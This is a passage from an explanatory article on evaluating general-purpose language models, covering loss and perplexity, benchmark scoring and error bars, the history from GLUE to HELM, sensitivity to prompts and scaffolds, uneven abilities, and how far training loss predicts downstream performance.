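# Building new evaluations for general-purpose language models

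## What does it mean to evaluate a language model?

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. It can use these probabilities to write text one piece at a time. An evaluation is a procedure for measuring a model's behaviour. Someone gives the model tasks, records its output, and applies a rule that converts the record into a number. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. However, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself and notes that others call that a benchmark.

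Most models that people now evaluate are general-purpose, meaning that developers train them without one specific end task in mind and people use them for many tasks. Testers cannot simply check whether such a model does its job, because it has no single job. What they can measure depends first on how developers build these models.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token is usually close to a word, but in other languages tokens tend to be shorter. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For their example phrase "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities,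 adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase.

A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. After the prompt "Q: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", the most likely next token is "Charles", and then "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token more probability. Instruction tuning continues this next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training makes similar responses more likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with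 a clear right answer, such as mathematics. The model attempts the problems, a program checks its attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

### Training loss and perplexity

Pretraining requires a number for how bad the predictions are. This is the training loss, also known as cross-entropy: the average negative log probability that the model gives to the next token of text. For a text of T tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on,

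L = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

The logarithm is the natural one. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing, since log 1 = 0, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose a text goes on with the four tokens "the train was late":

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| train | 0.10 | 2.303 |
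| was | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| late | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, so the loss is 4.605 / 4 = 1.151, where lower is better. Half of the loss comes from the word "train".

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Taking the exponential turns the sum of logarithms back into a product, which gives

perplexity = exp(L) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

In the example the four probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or 3.16. On average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. Another that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on a text of four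 reds and a blue. They also report the perplexities of simple models on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*: 962 for a model that uses only word frequency, 170 for one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the preceding two.

When models are compared by perplexity, the text must not have been in their training data, or the perplexity will be artificially low. The models should also split text into tokens in the same way. If another model also gave "the train was late" a total probability of 0.01 but split it into five tokens rather than four, its perplexity would be 2.51 instead of 3.16, though it predicted the text no better.

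Loss takes little compute to measure and requires no questions or answer keys. But most people want a language model to do downstream tasks, such as answering questions or fixing code, rather than predict text for its own sake. Jurafsky and Martin advise confirming any gain in perplexity on a real task, because better perplexity usually, but not necessarily, comes with better task performance.

### From one question to a score

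MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was for years the best-known benchmark for language models. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of its high-school mathematics items concerns made-up units: 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the question is how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. (42 baps make 70 yaps, which make 40 daps, so the answer is C.)

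The prompt contains more than the question. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, the first line announces multiple-choice questions about high-school mathematics. Two solved questions follow, each with its correct letter, and the prompt ends with the item about daps, "Answer:" and a blank. The solved questions mainly show the format, so even examples with wrong answers can raise a model's score.

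Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, describes two common ways to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and take the highest, or let the model write and have a program search the text for the chosen letter. The first method can credit a model with a correct answer when it would have written something else. The second depends on the program finding the answer, but it is the only one available for most commercial models, because their providers do not release the probabilities.

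Each item is scored 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average over all items. Interpreting that score requires reference points, such as the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* reports that on MMLU, crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would get 89.8%.

When a model answers each item several times, there is more than one way to combine the results into a score. Suppose a model gets an item right on 30% of its attempts and makes five independent attempts. Its expected score is 30% if the attempts are averaged, 83% if one success is enough (pass@5), and 16% if a majority must be right. Each rule is legitimate for some purpose, but a score means little unless the rule is stated. The same is true of the rest of the test setup (the prompt, tools, surrounding software and computing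 budget).

### How much of a score is chance

A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions would probably not score exactly 80% on another 1,000 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions, and asks how far the score is likely to lie from the average over the whole pool. If the model gets a share p of the items right, a single item's score has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

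SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the interval around 80% extends more than five points to each side.

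Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 1,000 items, three points above the first. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.7 points, and the gap would be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so Miller subtracts the scores item by item. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points, and the same gap is 2.4 standard errors. This method only requires keeping the item-level results.

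Miller also calculates that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, arrives at a similar minimum of 1,000 from experience, because researchers stop using a test whose scores fluctuate too much from one saved version of a model to the next.

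The simple formula for the standard error fails in two common situations. The first is when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In Miller's data for DROP, a reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points by the simple formula and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping. The second is when the benchmark is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred items, the usual method tends to understate the uncertainty badly. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20, but a model with a true success rate of 90% would get that score about one time in eight.

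These statistical methods are not new, but rankings are often published without them. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, was applied to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### What people evaluate for

Developers run most evaluations before a model is finished. To choose between two mixtures of training data, they train a small model on each and compare the results. They do this many times, so the test must run quickly, use little compute and give consistent results, and it must work on weak models. For these small experiments, Open Evals recommends removing the lettered options from multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers, because models learn to handle the A-to-D format only after a lot of training.

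Someone comparing finished models is mainly concerned with whether the comparison is fair. The International Network holds that models should always be graded identically but need not be given identical prompts, because a prompt that suits one model and confuses another reveals little about what the second could do. For a buyer, how closely the test resembles the intended work matters more than whether the grading or prompts are identical.

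Forecasting requires a series of measurements. Developers fit scaling laws to results from small models and use them to extrapolate to larger ones. These laws are formulas that predict loss or performance from model size, data or computing power. A test contributes little to the fit if half the models in the series get everything wrong, or everything right.

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do for someone who tries hard to use it, for instance to carry out a cyberattack. A low score from a poorly written prompt could make the model seem safer than it is. Testers therefore adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as they can make it, a process called elicitation. Tuning on the same items that produce the final score would inflate it, so the International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only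 on the rest. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, this leaves 200 to 300 for the result and raises the standard error at a score of 80% from 1.3 percentage points to between 2.3 and 2.8.

Regulators have begun to set conditions for this last use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. In the United States, the standards institute NIST drafted guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that these benchmarks cannot serve every purpose.

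### From GLUE to tests of general models

Until about 2018, researchers mostly used a separate dataset for each task. They labelled examples, trained a program on some of them and tested it on the rest. A program trained to judge film reviews could do nothing else. The benchmarks that changed this are now obsolete, but later ones kept much of their design.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into one score. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is favourable, and whether one sentence follows from another. Training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Some were deliberately small, to favour models that could carry knowledge over from one task to another. Researchers uploaded their models' answers to a website, which averaged the nine results and ranked the models publicly.

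GLUE scores rose faster than expected. The best system without substantial pretraining scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8, and Google's BERT 80.2. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance at 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*, and by early July 2019 a model had reached 88.4. The human baseline was modest, since it came from crowd workers who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Models were still far behind people on GLUE's separate diagnostic set, which tests things like negation and quantifiers. They scored 0.42 on a scale where people averaged 0.80.

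In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks, chosen from those left over from GLUE and about 30 outside proposals. In one task, the system must decide whom a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. The researchers had no principled way to weight the tasks, so they counted each equally. The pronoun task had 146 test items and another task had about 10,000, so one pronoun item affected the overall score as much as about 68 items in the larger task.

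*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general measure of progress in language understanding. According to Wei, the benchmarks later became saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart, and researchers stopped using them.

By then, people also used models differently. GLUE and SuperGLUE supplied training examples for their tasks, and developers adapted a model to each task before testing it. From 2019 on, researchers found that they could just type a task into the prompt. MMLU therefore offers only five worked examples per subject, meant for the prompt, and no training set like GLUE's. GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) became standard alongside MMLU. More than 400 contributors wrote 204 tasks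 for BIG-Bench, from arithmetic to recommending films, hoping to cover what no single dataset could. Wolfe reports that by early 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on BIG-Bench too.

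## Why is a general-purpose model harder to evaluate than a narrow one?

A spam filter has a single task, labelling emails as spam or not spam. To test it, its developers take several thousand emails that people have labelled, keep them out of the training data, and count how often the filter's label differs from the human one. An email provider can use the resulting error rate to decide whether to install the filter.

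In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute the ease of such tests to three properties. The target is self-evident because developers trained the filter to do exactly what the test measures. The scope is bounded because the filter only receives emails and returns one of two labels. The results are reproducible, so anyone who runs the filter on the same emails with the same scoring rule gets the same error rate. All three properties are weaker for a general-purpose model.

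Pretraining gives a general-purpose model only one target, predicting the next token, so evaluators pick a broad ability, such as reasoning, and write questions that seem to require it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues call the link between these abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the questions rarely resemble what people use the models for.

A general-purpose model has no fixed scope because it will attempt any task that someone can describe in words. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives examples from policing. The model that drafts an officer's email can also summarise a witness statement or sort referrals of vulnerable people by urgency, and each new use requires only a prompt. Narrow tools required labelled data and specialist engineers, so there were few enough of them for auditors to keep up.

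Reproducibility suffers less than the other two. If evaluators publish their full setup, others can repeat the test and get nearly the same score. But a different prompt or different tools may change the score, and users rarely work with the evaluators' setup.

### Too many uses to test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model does 50 tasks in each of 100 occupations, in 10 languages and with 5 different setups. That makes

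100 × 50 × 10 × 5 = 250,000 combinations

At a score of 80%, 100 test items for each combination give a standard error of 4 percentage points. The evaluator needs 25 million items to test every combination this way.

According to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), the US government's occupational database, O\*NET, lists 923 occupations with 18,796 task requirements. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) count 5,806 tasks that involve a computer. Testing a model on those tasks alone, in 10 languages and 5 setups with 100 items for each combination, would take about 29 million items.

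An evaluator who only wants an overall average needs far fewer items. The size of the pool hardly affects the standard error, so 1,000 items drawn at random from the 25 million would be enough. However, a meaningful random draw requires a list of what people use the model for and how often, which evaluators seldom have. The average is also of little use to a hospital that wants to know how well the model writes discharge letters in Portuguese, because the random draw would almost certainly include no such letters.

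Existing benchmarks are far from a random sample of tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a language model to match 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. In an agent benchmark, the model acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks and cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, though a single matching task is enough for a category to count as covered. Most of the tasks concern computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The study estimates that management is 88% digital, but it accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. The likely reason is that programming tasks are easy to state and check.

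A wider collection of benchmarks has gaps too. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks by O\*NET's 41 general work activities and finds none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. Some of the other activities are thinly covered. For example, the paper lists MMLU, a multiple-choice test, under "Assisting and Caring for Others."

A model's performance on some tasks predicts its performance on the rest to a considerable degree, which could save developers many test runs. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that scores on five benchmarks could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. However, half the errors are larger than 3.9 points, and close competitors often differ by less than that. The method also works only for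 benchmarks on which other models already have scores. It cannot predict how well a model does legal work until someone has written a test of legal work and run it on several models.

### Early attempts at breadth: MMLU, BIG-Bench and HELM

MMLU's idea of breadth comes from school and university, with subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. As Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate admission tests and the US medical licensing examination. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. The questions are multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and had no standard metric. MMLU therefore covers many of the subjects people take exams in, but leaves out writing, conversation and tasks that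 take several steps in an environment.

BIG-Bench let anyone submit a task. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its organisers argued that earlier benchmarks mostly tested abilities researchers already knew models had, and so could not reveal new or unexpected ones. The open call produced great variety, but the collection followed no plan for what to include. BIG-Bench was also a lot of work to run. Wei, who counts it among his favourite evaluations, recalls that some tasks required the model's probabilities and others its generated text, which took different software. He believes this and the large number of subsets kept it from catching on.

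*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) first classifies the possible uses of a language model by task, domain and language. It then selects 16 core scenarios from this scheme and lists what it leaves out, such as every language except English. Its seven metrics include accuracy, fairness, toxicity, efficiency, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to changes such as typos. It covers 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios test narrower matters, such as copying from copyrighted text.

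HELM also showed how patchy earlier testing had been. Before it, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%. This took 17.4 million queries, or about 580,000 per model. The calculation above gave 25 million items for one model, about 43 times as many.

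Breadth made both BIG-Bench and HELM harder to use, and the much simpler MMLU became the standard. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, averaged over the scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) counts 65,000 examples in the core of the benchmark. Wei calls the first version a great effort with "way too many metrics and subsets", and says he can't think of any great evaluation without a single-number metric. A later version, HELM Lite, has ten scenarios. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used HELM Lite instead of the full suite because it was more manageable.

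### How much the test setup matters

Small details of a prompt can change a model's answers. Liang and colleagues report that the same model's accuracy on the same scenario could range from 30% to 80%, depending on the exact form of a prompt with worked examples. They tested models from 2022 or earlier, but newer models are still sensitive to wording.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of up to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a hard version of MATH. One language model reworded each problem about 20 times on average, and another discarded versions that changed the answer. One problem asks for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, one of the stronger models, solved the original and a version addressed to an artist with an unusual bookshelf. But when another version split the problem into smaller questions, Phi-4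 replied that it did not have enough information.

On GSM8K as a whole, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. The score drops to 38.2% if a problem counts as solved only when the model gets every version right, and rises to 99.2% if one correct version is enough. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these strict and lenient scores averaged 74.7 points.

Such extremes overstate what a user would notice. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The effect of a single kind of change is more informative. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and splitting a problem into smaller questions did so for 48.9%. These effects are still large, but no person checked whether the rewordings kept their meaning or whether the language model used as a judge graded the answers correctly.

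A German public-sector benchmark, *MÖVE* (2026), found a milder effect. It gave 15 models more generic and more specific versions of a prompt. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. But some models in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close together, moved by up to seven places.

When a model works as an agent, the setup also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of what it has done and turns its output into actions. Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real problems in software projects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard that share a model but use different scaffolds. Scores for the same model spanned a median of 15.6 points. These entries also differed in other ways,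 such as the team and its effort, and even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold spanned a median of 5.4 points.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a cleaner but much smaller comparison on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved between 6 and 10 of the same 15 tasks when only the scaffold changed.

Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold. In the SWE-bench results gathered by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three recent open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the weakest. The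 scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But most of the scores were above 90%, which left little room for a difference. Kimi K3, one of the three models, also used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not solve this problem, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They define the reliability of a ranking of models, from 0 to 1, as

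reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(n × k))

Here n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R the remaining variance. As n grows, T/n and R/(n × k) shrink towards zero, but S/k stays the same. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the estimated reliability is 0.148, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would add no more than about 0.10 to reliability on any of the nine benchmarks analysed this way.

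Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps much more, raising the projected reliability of a ranking across varied agent tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. These are rough estimates, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Reliability is less of a concern for someone choosing a model and scaffold together, because Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of these complete systems.

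### Uneven ability

People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, and exams rely on this. The assumption is riskier for language models. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, which is about the score from guessing. Each subject has at least 100 questions, so the standard errors are at most 5 points and chance cannot explain the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also found unevenness within a single topic: GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

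The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes leading systems that could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. Researchers now call this uneven pattern of abilities jagged. Any list of such weaknesses soon goes out of date, so a tester cannot assume that the next model will have the same ones.

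According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI's errors differ from those of earlier technologies in being local and hard to anticipate. A model can answer one prompt correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. An average over both kinds of task would have hidden this difference.

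A model with a higher average score can also fail tasks that a weaker one passes. On *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the underlying problem in a piece of professional work without a hint, GPT-5.4 passed 21 tasks that the top-scoring model failed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a buyer who needs one of those tasks could be worse off with the top-scoring model.

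One possible remedy is to measure what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates test items on 18 scales, with written instructions for assigning each level. A model's results on the rated items show how high a demand it can handle on each scale. A second program then uses the demand levels to predict whether the model will succeed on a new item. The predictions remained good for tasks and benchmarks outside the original data, where average scores predict individual items poorly. This reduces the need to test every use separately, as long as the scales include whatever makes the new task hard.

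### Long answers and unexpected abilities

A general-purpose model often returns a page of text, which is harder to grade than the label a spam filter returns. Relins and Birks point out that the same fact can be stated in countless valid ways, and that an answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Popular benchmarks mostly avoid this difficulty by requiring a letter, a number or code that a program can check. According to Wei, models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests for these tasks, so researchers stopped measuring performance on them.

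Other abilities go untested because nobody expected them. The developers of a spam filter know what it can do, because they chose the task and labelled the examples. A general-purpose model picks up many abilities from its training text without anyone choosing them. BIG-Bench's open call was one way to look for unexpected abilities, though contributors could only submit tasks they had thought of. The problem is most serious for dangerous abilities, since people may take the lack of a bad result as a sign of safety when no one has run the relevant test.

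### Narrow systems fail outside their tests too

Narrow models can be hard to evaluate too. A spam filter's error rate applies to emails like those in the test set, but spammers keep changing their emails to get past filters. The correct label isn't always clear either, since people disagree about whether a shop's newsletter is spam. Wang, Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations of task-specific systems still have technical and institutional problems. Relins and Birks argue for a sharp distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems, but they also say that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice shows that such systems are not guaranteed to be safe.

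A general-purpose model used for only one job can be tested much like a narrow one. A company that uses it just to sort incoming email can fix the prompt, collect labelled emails and measure an error rate. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from asking how good a model is in general, when many users only need to know how well it does a particular job in a particular setup.

Narrow and general-purpose models differ largely in degree when it comes to coverage and dependence on the setup. The lack of a clear target is a deeper problem. Relins and Birks argue that the developers of a narrow system had settled in advance what a correct output was, however badly the system performed. For a legal analysis or an intelligence summary, experts may disagree about what is correct even after they have read the answer.

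## How much does training loss say about what a model can do?

Measuring training loss requires no judgement about which answer is correct, because the correct next token is already in the text. Grading a legal analysis does require such judgement, and experts may disagree. Loss also takes few resources to measure and changes smoothly as a model improves, and developers can predict it before they train a large model, so they have long used it to compare designs. How much a lower loss improves performance on downstream tasks depends on what else differs between the models.

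### Why developers rely on loss

Developers usually measure loss on validation text, which they keep out of the training data. The measurement takes one pass over the text, and every token counts as a test item. Even when a model is far too weak to answer exam questions, a small improvement still lowers its loss slightly, so loss can separate models that all score at chance on a benchmark.

The usual scaling law for loss depends on the number of parameters N (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens D. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most widely used form:

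L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the results of small training runs.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget C forces a choice between a larger model and more data. At the best choice, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β stay in a fixed proportion to each other, and the loss above E falls as a power of compute:

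L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

For example, if α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss above E by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

Researchers can predict a large model's loss very accurately from small training runs. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a handful of small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, and were accurate to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined.

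Scaling laws are also easy to get wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, and developers who followed them trained their models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the trouble with small models on hyperparameters, settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Even with many runs, their forecasts for much larger models were unreliable, because estimates of E varied widely between samples of runs.

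### How an average hides ability

Loss gives every token equal weight, but some tokens matter far more to whether an answer is right. Most of a mathematical solution is routine, such as the words that connect one step to the next. A few tokens determine whether the solution is correct, such as those where the writer chooses a method or a sign.

Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which ten are decisive, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at each of those ten places. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. More training then raises the probability to 0.9 at the ten places and changes nothing else. The chance of getting all ten right rises to 0.9^10, or 35%, but the average loss falls by only

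10 × (log 0.9 − log 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.006

Another model could reduce its loss by the same amount by improving only on routine tokens. If its probability for each of the other 990 tokens rose from 0.800 to 0.805, its loss would also fall by about 0.006, but its chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right would still be 0.1%.

This calculation is too strict, because a real model can correct a mistake or reach the answer by another route. But the average still discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that predicts a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy at earlier points in training. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the loss. Some of this improvement may come from using the earlier accuracies, or from not assuming a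 particular curve.

### From log probability to multiple-choice accuracy

Testers can score a multiple-choice benchmark by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. Accuracy is then calculated from probabilities, as the loss is, but it is much harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks to look for the point at which the predictability disappears.

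To score a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next and exponentiates it to get a probability. The tester then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

At each step, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute. At the start, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Exponentiating had no effect on rank correlations because it leaves the order of the models unchanged. After they restricted the calculation to the listed options, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

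The restriction does so much damage because the result now depends on the wrong answers too. The following made-up figures show how a better prediction can lose the point:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.22 | 2.53 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 |
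| Correct answer's share of the total | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns twice as much probability to the correct answer, but even more to one wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions may not remove these fluctuations, because each point depends on whether one particular wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one.

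The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its explanation does not directly apply to tasks such as writing a program, which have no list of wrong answers. The difficulty in those tasks is closer to that of the ten decisive tokens.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Two models can have almost the same loss and still perform differently on a downstream task. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), when developers commonly assumed that a model with a lower loss would also do better on downstream tasks. They trained small models to fill in missing tokens in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known grammatical rules, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196.

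One model, trained in the normal way, reached a loss of 3.204. Another reached 3.206, but its training included an extra objective meant to harm its performance on later tasks. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure. The classifier was right 49.2% of the time with the first model and 42.3% with the second. With a lookup table of the exact probabilities, which had the lowest possible loss, it was right only 39.7% of the time.

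Liu and colleagues also found that normally trained models with almost the same loss performed differently. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and performance kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. The better models tended to be those whose loss changed least when their parameters shifted slightly. These differences appeared close to the lowest possible loss, which the researchers thought would take too much computation to reach on real text.

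In experiments on real text, loss tracked ability more closely. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same basic design. When they plotted scores on 12 tasks against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained more briefly if their losses were equal.

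Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then varied the conditions that Du and colleagues had held fixed. Using over 6,000 saved versions of models, they fitted curves of the form

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

Here L_text is the loss on ordinary text, and L_task is the loss on the correct answers to a task's questions. E_text and E_task are the lowest values each loss can reach with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer made little difference, as did switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. Changing the model size made almost none.

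This study measures the loss on correct answers, which is the starting point of the calculation that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. It therefore leaves out the later steps, which weaken the link to accuracy. For example, a Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge answers closely followed the fitted curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that loss is a sufficient guide for improving a model's design when the training data stays fixed. They tested this on where to place the layers that keep a model's internal values in a stable range, a question that took the field years to settle. When they plotted accuracy on several easy tasks against loss, models with both placements followed the same trend. Loss is not a reliable guide for choosing between two sets of training data.

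### Comparing models with different tokenizers

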